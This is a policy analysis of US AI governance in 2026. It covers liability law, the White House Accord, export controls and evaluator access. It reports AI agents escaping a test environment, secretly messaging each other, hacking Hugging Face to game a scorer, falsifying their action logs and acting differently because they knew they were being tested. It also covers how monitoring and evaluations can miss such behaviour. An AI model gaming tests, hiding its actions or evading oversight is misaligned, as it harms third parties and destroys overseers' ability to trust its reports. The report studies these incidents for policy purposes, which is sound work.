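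State governments have also sued. On 14 October, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and Nebraska, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found that many of the accusations resembled earlier claims against Meta, which had settled in August. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack followed a month later.

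When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) appeared on 1 December, a San Francisco court had not yet decided whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. The cases show that liability can prompt changes before a verdict. Thubron reports that after the Raine suit, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s. But the cases concern released products and identifiable victims, so even a clear win for the families would leave much undecided about liability for an accident during a test.

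### Bills that would change who pays

Congress could settle some of these disputes by statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general could sue over a faulty design or a missing warning, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. A business that substantially modified or deliberately misused a system could also be liable. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that Hawley's legislation would set back American AI and the economy.

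Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would go further. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), victims would not have to prove that a safer design existed if the actual one was "manifestly unreasonable". Courts would also ignore contract terms that waived users' rights or unreasonably limited a company's liability, which could weaken defences based on terms of service. On 7 October, a House Democrat released another draft meant to make it easier to sue developers, according to Grande's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026).

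Neither a product rule nor a ban on waivers directly addresses an agent that hacks a company without being told to. The main federal hacking law covers people who "intentionally" break into a computer, and OpenAI's staff did not intend their models to attack Hugging Face. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would cover anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers who failed to take reasonable precautions would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or should have known, that an agent could hack.

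OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face attack, so either provision might have applied. Under the bill, a court would no longer have to find that anyone intended the break-in. It would still have to decide what counted as reckless or reasonable, which is the central difficulty of negligence.

Civil penalties, such as those the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced for the SAFE AI Act, can address a danger before it has hurt anyone. The money normally goes to the government, however, so a company in Hugging Face's position would still need its own claim to recover its costs.

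In September, Senate leaders were negotiating a duty of care that would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that they also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court.

### Compliance as evidence and as a defence

In an ordinary negligence case, a developer's compliance with an official safety standard is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still decide that the developer should have done more. Following common industry practice is also evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't guarantee a successful defense. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because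 an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Violating a standard usually carries more weight in a negligence case than complying with one. In many states, violating a safety law can itself establish negligence if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm to people like the victim. California's SB 53 does not let private people sue for a violation, as National Law Review notes. But a victim suing for negligence could still cite the developer's published framework and argue that the developer had ignored its own idea of reasonable care. Official standards would make negligence easier to apply to AI because a jury could compare the developer's conduct with them.

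A legislature can go further and make compliance a defence. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they published information about how they trained their models and what the models were meant to do, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). This would have given companies more certainty and the public more information. However, a developer could publish an accurate description of a dangerous model and still receive protection.

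Suppose a standard requires a developer to check its test environment for escapes once a day, and the developer discovers that its agents can escape and do damage within an hour. Making compliance a complete defence would let the developer save money by continuing to check once a day. If compliance is only evidence of reasonable care, the developer has to check more often or risk paying damages.

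Under a compromise, courts would presume that a compliant developer had been careful, but a victim could overcome that presumption by showing that the developer knew of a danger the standard had missed. Developers would then still have a reason to look beyond the minimum, as Shavell's case for using both regulation and liability requires. As with enforced safety plans, the law would also have to require tests that could reveal such dangers, or developers would have a reason not to run them.

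OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law rejects a blanket safe harbour and supports liability for severe harms, but it states this only as a general principle. Khan argues that the blueprint's other duties rely on liability for enforcement, so their force depends on someone turning that principle into a standard that courts can apply.

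## The case for existing law and voluntary commitments

Opponents of a new regulator think that courts, existing agencies and companies' own commitments can deal with most of the harm from AI, and that a new agency would add cost without adding much knowledge. The Trump administration takes this position in public. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The administration has been less restrained in practice, using export controls in June 2026 to cut off a model worldwide.

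### The argument from existing agencies

Congress usually creates agencies to gather expertise it lacks. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, which the free-market think tank R Street published after Sam Altman discussed licensing with senators in May 2023, argues that this reason doesn't apply to AI. Engineers who build medical and driving models share some technical knowledge, but deciding whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm takes medical knowledge, and deciding how a driverless car should behave near a school takes knowledge of roads. The Food and Drug Administration and the federal highway safety agency already employ those experts, and both can force dangerous products off the market.

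An agency responsible for every use of AI would have to duplicate much of the government, and R Street warns that the agency would become "a shadow legislator". The United States has never had a single regulator for software, computers or consumer electronics. It has relied on lawsuits, consumer protection law, rules for particular uses, and competition.

R Street also expects a new agency to favour the largest AI companies, which would help write its first rules and could ask for requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. This is a real danger, but many existing agencies also regulate particular industries, so giving them responsibility for AI would spread the risk of capture without removing it.

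The argument works best against an agency for all uses of AI, which is the idea R Street was answering. The main bills of late 2026 are much narrower. They cover dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and testing a model for those does take special expertise. Existing agencies' powers to recall products such as cars, drugs and toys are also of little use when an unreleased model escapes a test and attacks another company, because no product has been sold. R Street itself would have officials look for serious risks that existing bodies miss and strengthen those bodies first. Giving CAISI more power would fit that advice fairly well.

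Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the administration's AI task force, also thinks existing law is adequate for AI. In an interview described in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he pointed to consumer protection law, product liability and the Department of Justice. He compared AI to aviation, where he said the country had promoted both the industry and safety.

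Aviation is an awkward precedent for his side because the Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new airliner design before passengers can fly in it. The agency also had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996, when Congress removed that duty after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people.

### How companies bind themselves

Supporters of existing law expect companies to fill some of its gaps through private ordering, which means making rules for themselves and one another without a statute. A developer can publish a safety policy, sign contracts with customers, set terms of use for its models or agree on standards with other developers. These commitments differ in who can enforce them.

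A developer can usually rewrite its own safety policy, but a contract binds it more firmly because the other party can sue. For example, a bank might require a developer to tell it within 24 hours if a model escapes from a test, and could claim damages if the developer did not. But the bank would bargain for protection against its own losses, and the strangers whom an escaped model might harm would not be part of the negotiation.

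Terms of use can restrain even a powerful customer if the developer is prepared to lose that customer. Anthropic barred the US military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors.

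Judge Rita Lin found that the designation violated the statute's safeguards. The statute required Hegseth to determine in writing that milder measures were unavailable, and she concluded that he had stated this without actually determining it. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the official then negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Anthropic kept its terms in that dispute partly because a court could review the government's response.

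Commitments are hardest to keep when they help a company's rivals. Suppose two developers are deciding whether to pause for three months to fix a security problem. Fixing it would save each of them $1 billion in expected losses from accidents. A developer that paused alone would lose $2 billion in sales to the other, but if both paused, each would lose only $0.5 billion.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
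|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | Gains $0.5 billion | Loses $1 billion |
| Developer continues | Gains $2 billion | Gains nothing |

A developer earns more by continuing development whether or not its rival pauses, yet both would be better off if both paused. They could try to agree to pause, but plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

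### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made such a commitment on its own in 2023, when it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It weakened the promise in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

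The pledge therefore failed in the situation where the example would lead us to expect it to fail. No outsider could hold Anthropic to the old version. California's SB 53 requires a developer to explain important changes to its published framework but doesn't forbid them.

Anthropic has since slowed down without having firmly promised to. Common Dreams reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after new disclosures about agents breaching outside systems. Companies can evidently restrain themselves voluntarily when incidents are recent and public attention is high.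 But each company decides when to stop and resume, and outsiders can't easily verify a six-week delay without knowing the original schedule.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an attempt to get the leading companies to make the same promises. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The text fits on one page and describes four layers of control:

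1. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and prevents them from hacking or getting into other systems unexpectedly.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

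Suppose a developer installs an alarm that sounds when an agent in a test contacts the internet. The internal team has a harmless agent try to reach the internet and finds that the alarm misses one route. Engineers close the route, the outside auditor repeats the test, and the board committee reads both reports. Checks like these might have exposed the weaknesses behind several of the summer's incidents.

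However, the Accord sets no limit on danger. An auditor could confirm that a filter blocks 90 per cent of requests for help with a dangerous virus, exactly as the developer intended, even if nobody had decided whether 90 per cent is enough. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the Accord also creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring compares the Accord to the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in July and September 2023. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and said it might make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law.

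Critics doubt that companies can be trusted to police themselves. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. If so, a voluntary scheme would demand more of companies each year, while competition would still push them to cut corners.

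### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Clayton leads it with Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

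The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what government should do about them. It is also expected to examine how companies report AI incidents and whether agencies could respond better with their existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts the 120 days from the charter, which would make the report due on 12 February 2027. Counting from the Force's creation would make it due on 1 February.

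The Accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the Force and the six companies agreed on one, and the White House published it in a statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
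| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls; "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. Deadlines make a broken promise easier to spot, since a reporter can ask each company in January who its auditor is. But Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies only have to hire auditors by the deadline and that there is no date for finishing an audit, and there are no penalties.

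Leaders of the Force have talked about going further. Clayton said the public wants to know that government is "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reports that the Force is considering compulsory incident reports. Clayton cited Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. Officials told the company to help the affected organizations and prevent a repeat. According to MeriTalk, Kupor suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check and enforce compliance. Both men still reject a general slowdown. But a compulsory reporting system with government inspectors would look much like regulation, and the Force would have to find a legal basis for it or ask Congress for one.

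### Review before release

The administration had already gone beyond voluntary audits in one respect. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that it spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI, until Anthropic announced in April its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. In June Trump signed an executive order, titled "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" according to Fortune (2026), that set up a voluntary process for officials to examine powerful models before release.

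Officials completed the detailed framework by the order's 1 August deadline. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) says that companies can submit a model up to 30 days before release, and that the government protects their intellectual property and confidential information. The threshold for which models the framework covers is classified.

The White House did not publish the framework. Semafor reported that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them in early August. A smaller developer outside the briefing would have struggled to decide whether to take part. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain's AI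 Security Institute, which tests models only by agreement.

### The order against Fable 5

The export-control directive of 12 June showed how the government might act against a model it considered dangerous. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in response. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so a developer that can't check every user's nationality may have to switch a model off for everybody.

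In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, described the controls on Fable and Mythos as "unprecedented". One legal difficulty is that customers of a hosted model receive answers, while the model stays on the developer's computers.

The Commerce Department had faced a similar question about renting out computing power, and had advised that export rules did not apply because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the department had supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. In November it nevertheless issued a rule covering remote access to advanced chips. A government lawyer defending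 the Fable directive could argue that some answers, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology. That argument would be stronger if the model's danger lay in hacking than if it lay in escaping human control.

The same November rule removed the export-control category for model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The category dated from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce. Its removal made the directive harder to repeat in one respect, because officials would now probably have to rely on broader powers over particular users or uses.

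### The Federal Trade Commission and the pressure on OpenAI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand a company's records without an AI statute, because it enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs, Reuters reported. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

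This power could give voluntary commitments some legal force. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had seen them, the commission could treat the statement as deception. It could then obtain an order and seek fines if the developer broke it. A promise to "aim to" hold a meeting would be much harder to enforce. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and it has no general power to approve models before release.

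A further problem is that Ferguson investigates the laboratories as chairman of the commission while also helping the government cooperate with them as a leader of the Force. He may learn more by doing both, but a company could reasonably wonder whether cooperating with the Force will affect the investigation.

States have also taken OpenAI to court. Lau and colleagues report that Florida asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack followed in November. Unlike the Accord, these cases could lead to an order that a judge can enforce, but they cannot easily produce a common rule for the industry because each concerns one company and one set of facts.

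### Whether a release now needs approval

No federal law requires approval for a frontier model, but in practice the largest developers appear to need it for their most powerful models. Hashim and colleagues wrote on 4 December that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's "current approach". Conner calls the system "de facto" licensing, and the blocked releases that Americans for Responsible Innovation describes also suggest that developers need approval. These accounts do not establish a legal power to require permission for every release.

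A developer may comply anyway because refusing is too risky. Suppose a voluntary review delays a release by a month and costs the developer $200 million in sales. If the developer skipped the review and the government then shut the model down, the developer would lose $3 billion. It would expect to lose less by accepting the review if it put the chance of a shutdown above 200/3,000, or about 6.7 per cent. After June, a developer could easily put the chance higher. It might accept the review even if it expected to win in court, because a year of litigation could outlast the model's commercial life.

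The government's legal position is therefore weaker than its practical influence. Officials can use or threaten to use several existing powers, but each has a gap.

| Existing power | How officials used it in 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on pre-release review | Invited developers to submit models for testing | Voluntary and cannot itself authorize a ban |
| Export controls | Led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 | Uncertain reach over models that customers use remotely |
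| Defense procurement law | Designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Needs written findings, which Judge Lin found inadequate |
| Consumer protection law | Opened an FTC inquiry into leading laboratories | Mostly addresses conduct after it happens |

### Speed without a published test

The clear advantage of this informal route is that officials who see a dangerous model this winter can act without waiting for Congress. The government restricted Fable 5 in June, while the main bills still hadn't passed in December. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills.

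Defenders add that secrecy is useful because a published threshold for hacking ability could reveal to attackers which abilities the government fears, and might help a developer train a model to score just below it. Clayton argues that officials need "candid and comprehensive" talks with companies, and a company may admit more in a private meeting than in a public filing. Informal review also lets officials change a test when a new danger appears without spending months writing a rule. Kupor's main argument against slowing down is that foreign competitors would carry on.

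These arguments support keeping some details secret, but not the whole framework. Two developers could submit equally dangerous models and receive different decisions, and neither could prove it. A company that has criticized the president might suspect that its model was delayed for political reasons, and Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department makes that suspicion hard to dismiss. Officials could also clear a dangerous model from a favoured company without outsiders noticing. Even the Cato Institute, which opposes vetting, objects to the secrecy.

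The arrangement may also be short-lived, because a later president could revoke the June order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. Lau and colleagues report that the incoming Democratic majorities plan to examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Hearings could reveal some of the missing record, but only after the decisions have been made.

The administration could fix part of the problem without a new statute. It could publish the kinds of danger it tests for, the deadline for an answer and a way to appeal, and keep the exact attack methods in a classified annex. After each review, it could announce the model's name, the result and a short reason. Trump could order all of this, but a developer would still need a court or Congress to hold officials to it.

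## Whether an overseer could see and judge a frontier model

Publishing the government's test results would help only if the tests can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. The other positions also assume that someone can make this distinction, whether an examiner, a private regulator or an expert witness in a lawsuit. These outsiders can do so only if developers give them enough access to the model, they have enough skilled people, and their tests can reveal the danger.

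### What evaluators could see in 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, says that in early 2026 it got more direct access to non-public information than earlier outside evaluations had allowed. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each supplied their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw reasoning, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI agents internally.

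METR investigated whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. In May it reported that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down, and that it expected the danger to grow within months. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR had not predicted that attack, but its general warning was sound, which is some evidence that outsiders with good access can judge a danger before it causes harm.

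METR had this access for only four weeks, on terms that favoured the companies. Any of the four could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, perhaps because it disliked what METR was finding, and METR would not have told the public. The companies could also remove non-public information from the report, though they could not veto its publication. METR avoided inviting comparisons between them and left out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant. METR says the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability.

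Government evaluators have weaker access to models that a company uses only internally, because the voluntary review under the June executive order comes in the 30 days before a release. The order's classified test covers hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). CAISI, which the government has renamed CAISSI, also depends on voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Nguyen and colleagues add that companies generally grant access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

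Congress could solve much of this problem by requiring access, as the SAFE draft and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would. A statute would have to name internal models, raw reasoning and records of past incidents, because otherwise a developer could hand over only a finished model.

### Whether there are enough people to look

CAISI has little money and no permanent director. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, November 2026). The think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. In April, the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is filling in.

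The AP comparison implies about $80 million a year for the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000. The EU AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office has many duties besides supervising frontier models.

Nobody keeps an official count of frontier releases. If each of the roughly five American laboratories released one new model a quarter, CAISI would have 20 to assess each year. Even if it spent its whole budget on them, it would have $500,000 for each, half of the $1 million a year that Thomas estimates a good engineer costs.

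The June 2026 House draft would authorize $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would be $5 million a year for each of the 20 models. But an authorization only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a narrower bill to put CAISI into law. In committee, Obernolte proposed raising CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need, according to FedScoop.

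One estimate suggests that $100 million a year for three years is about right for running an evaluator but too little to build one as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an adequate centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Setting it up would leave CAISI with $25 million to $145 million of the $300 million, or roughly $8 million to $48 million a year, which is below even the lowest estimate of running costs. Borrowing secure computers from another agency would help.

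Money alone would not solve the shortage of people. Khan points out that running a finished model is fairly cheap, so CAISI's main costs would be experts and classified computing. Congress could let CAISI hire faster, as it did for the programme that subsidizes chip factories, but the pay gap would remain because ordinary federal salaries stop at around $200,000.

A small team can still learn a lot if the company cooperates. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. The company gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and let them analyse the material at unusually high speed. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August, reconstructs the agents' behaviour in great detail.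 With only about five laboratories to supervise, a regulator might manage with a few dozen excellent people, though it would find the job much harder with 200 mediocre ones.

Decision-makers also have to use what the evaluators find. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government cut off access to it in June. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and business leaders, in which the evaluations seem to have mattered little.

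### What a passed test shows

Evaluators often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. A benchmark becomes less useful once the best models solve nearly every task. If last year's model scored 97 per cent and this year's scores 99 per cent, officials cannot tell whether the new model is slightly or far more capable. Evaluators therefore need a steady supply of harder tests. In October, for instance, the company Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks developed through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

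Very hard tests can also mislead. In July, OpenAI was using a hacking test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them, and that some tasks might have no known solution. If all 198 were impossible, a model that solved every other task would score 78 per cent. An official who saw that score might wrongly conclude that a better model could have solved more.

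A bigger problem is that tests can miss rare behaviour. Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and it never tries to break out of the test. A model that tried in 0.3 per cent of runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing (0.997 to the power of 1,000), so the testers cannot confidently rule out a rate that low. At that rate, if the company then launches 20,000 copies, it should expect about 60 of them to try.

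Those 60 might also recruit others. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments, and one of them set up a message board that about 1,200 used. Wijk and colleagues found that together the agents reached goals they probably could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this cooperation.

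Results also change with the way testers set up the model. The agents that drove the July attack had reduced safeguards and were using an unusually large amount of computing effort on each task. A tester who left the safeguards on, or stopped each agent after an hour, might have seen nothing alarming. Testers would need to try the model in several ways:

- with safeguards removed, to learn what it can do;
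- with safeguards on, to learn what customers will meet;
- in the form that the company's own researchers use, with the same tools and time limits.

The scoring method also affects what a test reveals. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. The agent might have made a serious mistake along the way, which a tester would find only by reading every step.

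A model may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. Volkswagen deceived regulators this way when it programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Nobody programmed OpenAI's agents to do anything similar, but they knew they were in a test and tried to work out how the automatic scorer would judge them. Some read the paper and code that described ExploitGym. They wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had found each answer as well as the answer itself. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

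At least a fifth of the agents the investigators sampled expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them minor. Their target was the scorer rather than people, but a human examiner would have relied on the same records. The agents showed no interest in changing their written reasoning, so the investigators could use it to tell what they were trying to do. An overseer without that reasoning would have had much less evidence of their intentions. Future models might learn to hide their reasoning too, so reading it may not always work.

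A failed safety test is much stronger evidence of danger than a passed one is of safety. If a model breaks into a replica of a hospital's network, officials know that it can. If it doesn't, they know only that one version, with particular tools and effort, did not do so in a limited number of attempts. Test results can therefore justify blocking some models, or allowing a limited release under close monitoring, but they cannot justify declaring a model safe in general.

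### What each design would have done about the Hugging Face attack

The attack was driven by an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In May, during training, the model's agents first found an unauthorized way to leave each other messages. Later that month, one OpenAI team noticed this and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board, and the company made repairs and resumed testing. About 700 agents joined the intrusion into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

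A check at release alone would therefore have missed the attack, and the seven positions would have reached the activity at different points.

| Position | Before the intrusion | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering models and agents | No, because Hadfield's registry covers models that a developer wants to deploy | No | A register of companies would provide a contact but would not identify the attacker |
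| Public regulator | Possibly, if government evaluators worked inside the company | Possibly, if they saw live warnings | Yes, through investigations and orders |
| Developers' own safety plans and standards | On paper, since California's law already covered internal models | No | Possibly, through an incident report |
| Supervised industry body | Yes under Thomas's plan, no under Hassabis's test before release | Only with continuous monitoring | Yes, through penalties |
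| Competing private regulators | Possibly under the July FRONTIER Act, which covers internal models | Only with continuous monitoring | Yes, through an extra assessment |
| Liability and insurance | Only through the fear of damages or an insurer's conditions | No | Yes |
| Existing law and voluntary commitments | On paper under the White House Accord, had it existed in July | No | Yes, through lawsuits and federal inquiries |

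The designs with the best chance of preventing the attack would have placed outside examiners in the company. An examiner who learned in late May that agents were reaching the internet would have had about six weeks to demand a repair. But access alone would not have been enough. OpenAI's staff had all the access they needed, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The examiner would also have needed the right to receive every report of an escape, enough skill to see why the message board mattered, and the power to halt the tests.

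The examiner would have had to inspect the test environment as well as the model. Even the SAFE draft's tests before internal use might not have prevented the harm, because it resulted from agents escaping ExploitGym, which was itself a test. Government evaluators could cause the same kind of accident if they isolated their own tests badly. Any law that requires dangerous tests should therefore set a minimum standard for isolating them.

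Intervening during the attack would have been difficult under every design, because OpenAI did not know about it until days after it peaked. An official with the power to issue an emergency order would not have known what to order. The emergency power in the July FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent catastrophic risk, which officials might have struggled to show in time even if they had known about the attack.

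Automatic monitoring would have had a better chance. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not check that report, so this is only OpenAI's account. If it is right, a simple rule could have shortened the attack by requiring any company that weakens a model's safeguards for a test to keep an independent monitoring system running and stop the test when it raises an alarm. A regulator, an industry body or an insurer could impose that rule.

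Even afterwards, outsiders saw only part of what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That left out the escapes during training and how OpenAI had handled them, which a regulator would most want to understand. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' account, although they say that, apart from the removals they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. An investigator with legal powers, like those who investigate plane crashes, could have followed the evidence back to May.

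### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from several evaluators testing the same model and publishing their results. Suppose CAISI, the British institute and METR each had the same unreleased model for the same month and estimated how often its agents would try to escape from a test. If their estimates were 1, 2 and 40 per cent, no law should let a release depend on just one evaluator. Similar estimates would be more reassuring, but the three might share a blind spot. Secretly planting a dangerous ability in the model might reveal that blind spot, and officials could use the same method to check private verifiers.

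The same experiment could measure how much access matters. One team might get only the version of the model customers use, while another got the model's raw reasoning, the internal version and the company's incident records. If the second team found many more dangers, Congress would know what to make developers hand over. If both teams found the same dangers, developers would have a better argument for keeping the rest private. The shared testing tools that Nguyen and colleagues propose would make it easier to tell whether a difference in findings came from the access or the test.

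Before a company starts using a new model, each evaluator should also record which kinds of incident it expects and how often. A year later, anyone could compare those predictions with what had happened, provided companies kept honest records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

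The United States government has moved away from this kind of openness. In a letter dated 26 June (Sen. Budd's office, 2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. AP reported in November that CAISI had stopped. For the classified standards, the Federation of American Scientists suggests an independent assessment by government-funded research centres that already have secure facilities. These centres could repeat some of the National Security Agency's tests and publish how often their results matched the agency's, without revealing what the tests were.

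METR tentatively plans to repeat its own exercise in late 2026. It would learn more about how much companies will tolerate if it publicly reported which companies withdrew and at what stage, instead of letting them withdraw silently.

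## Whether overseers would stay independent of the companies

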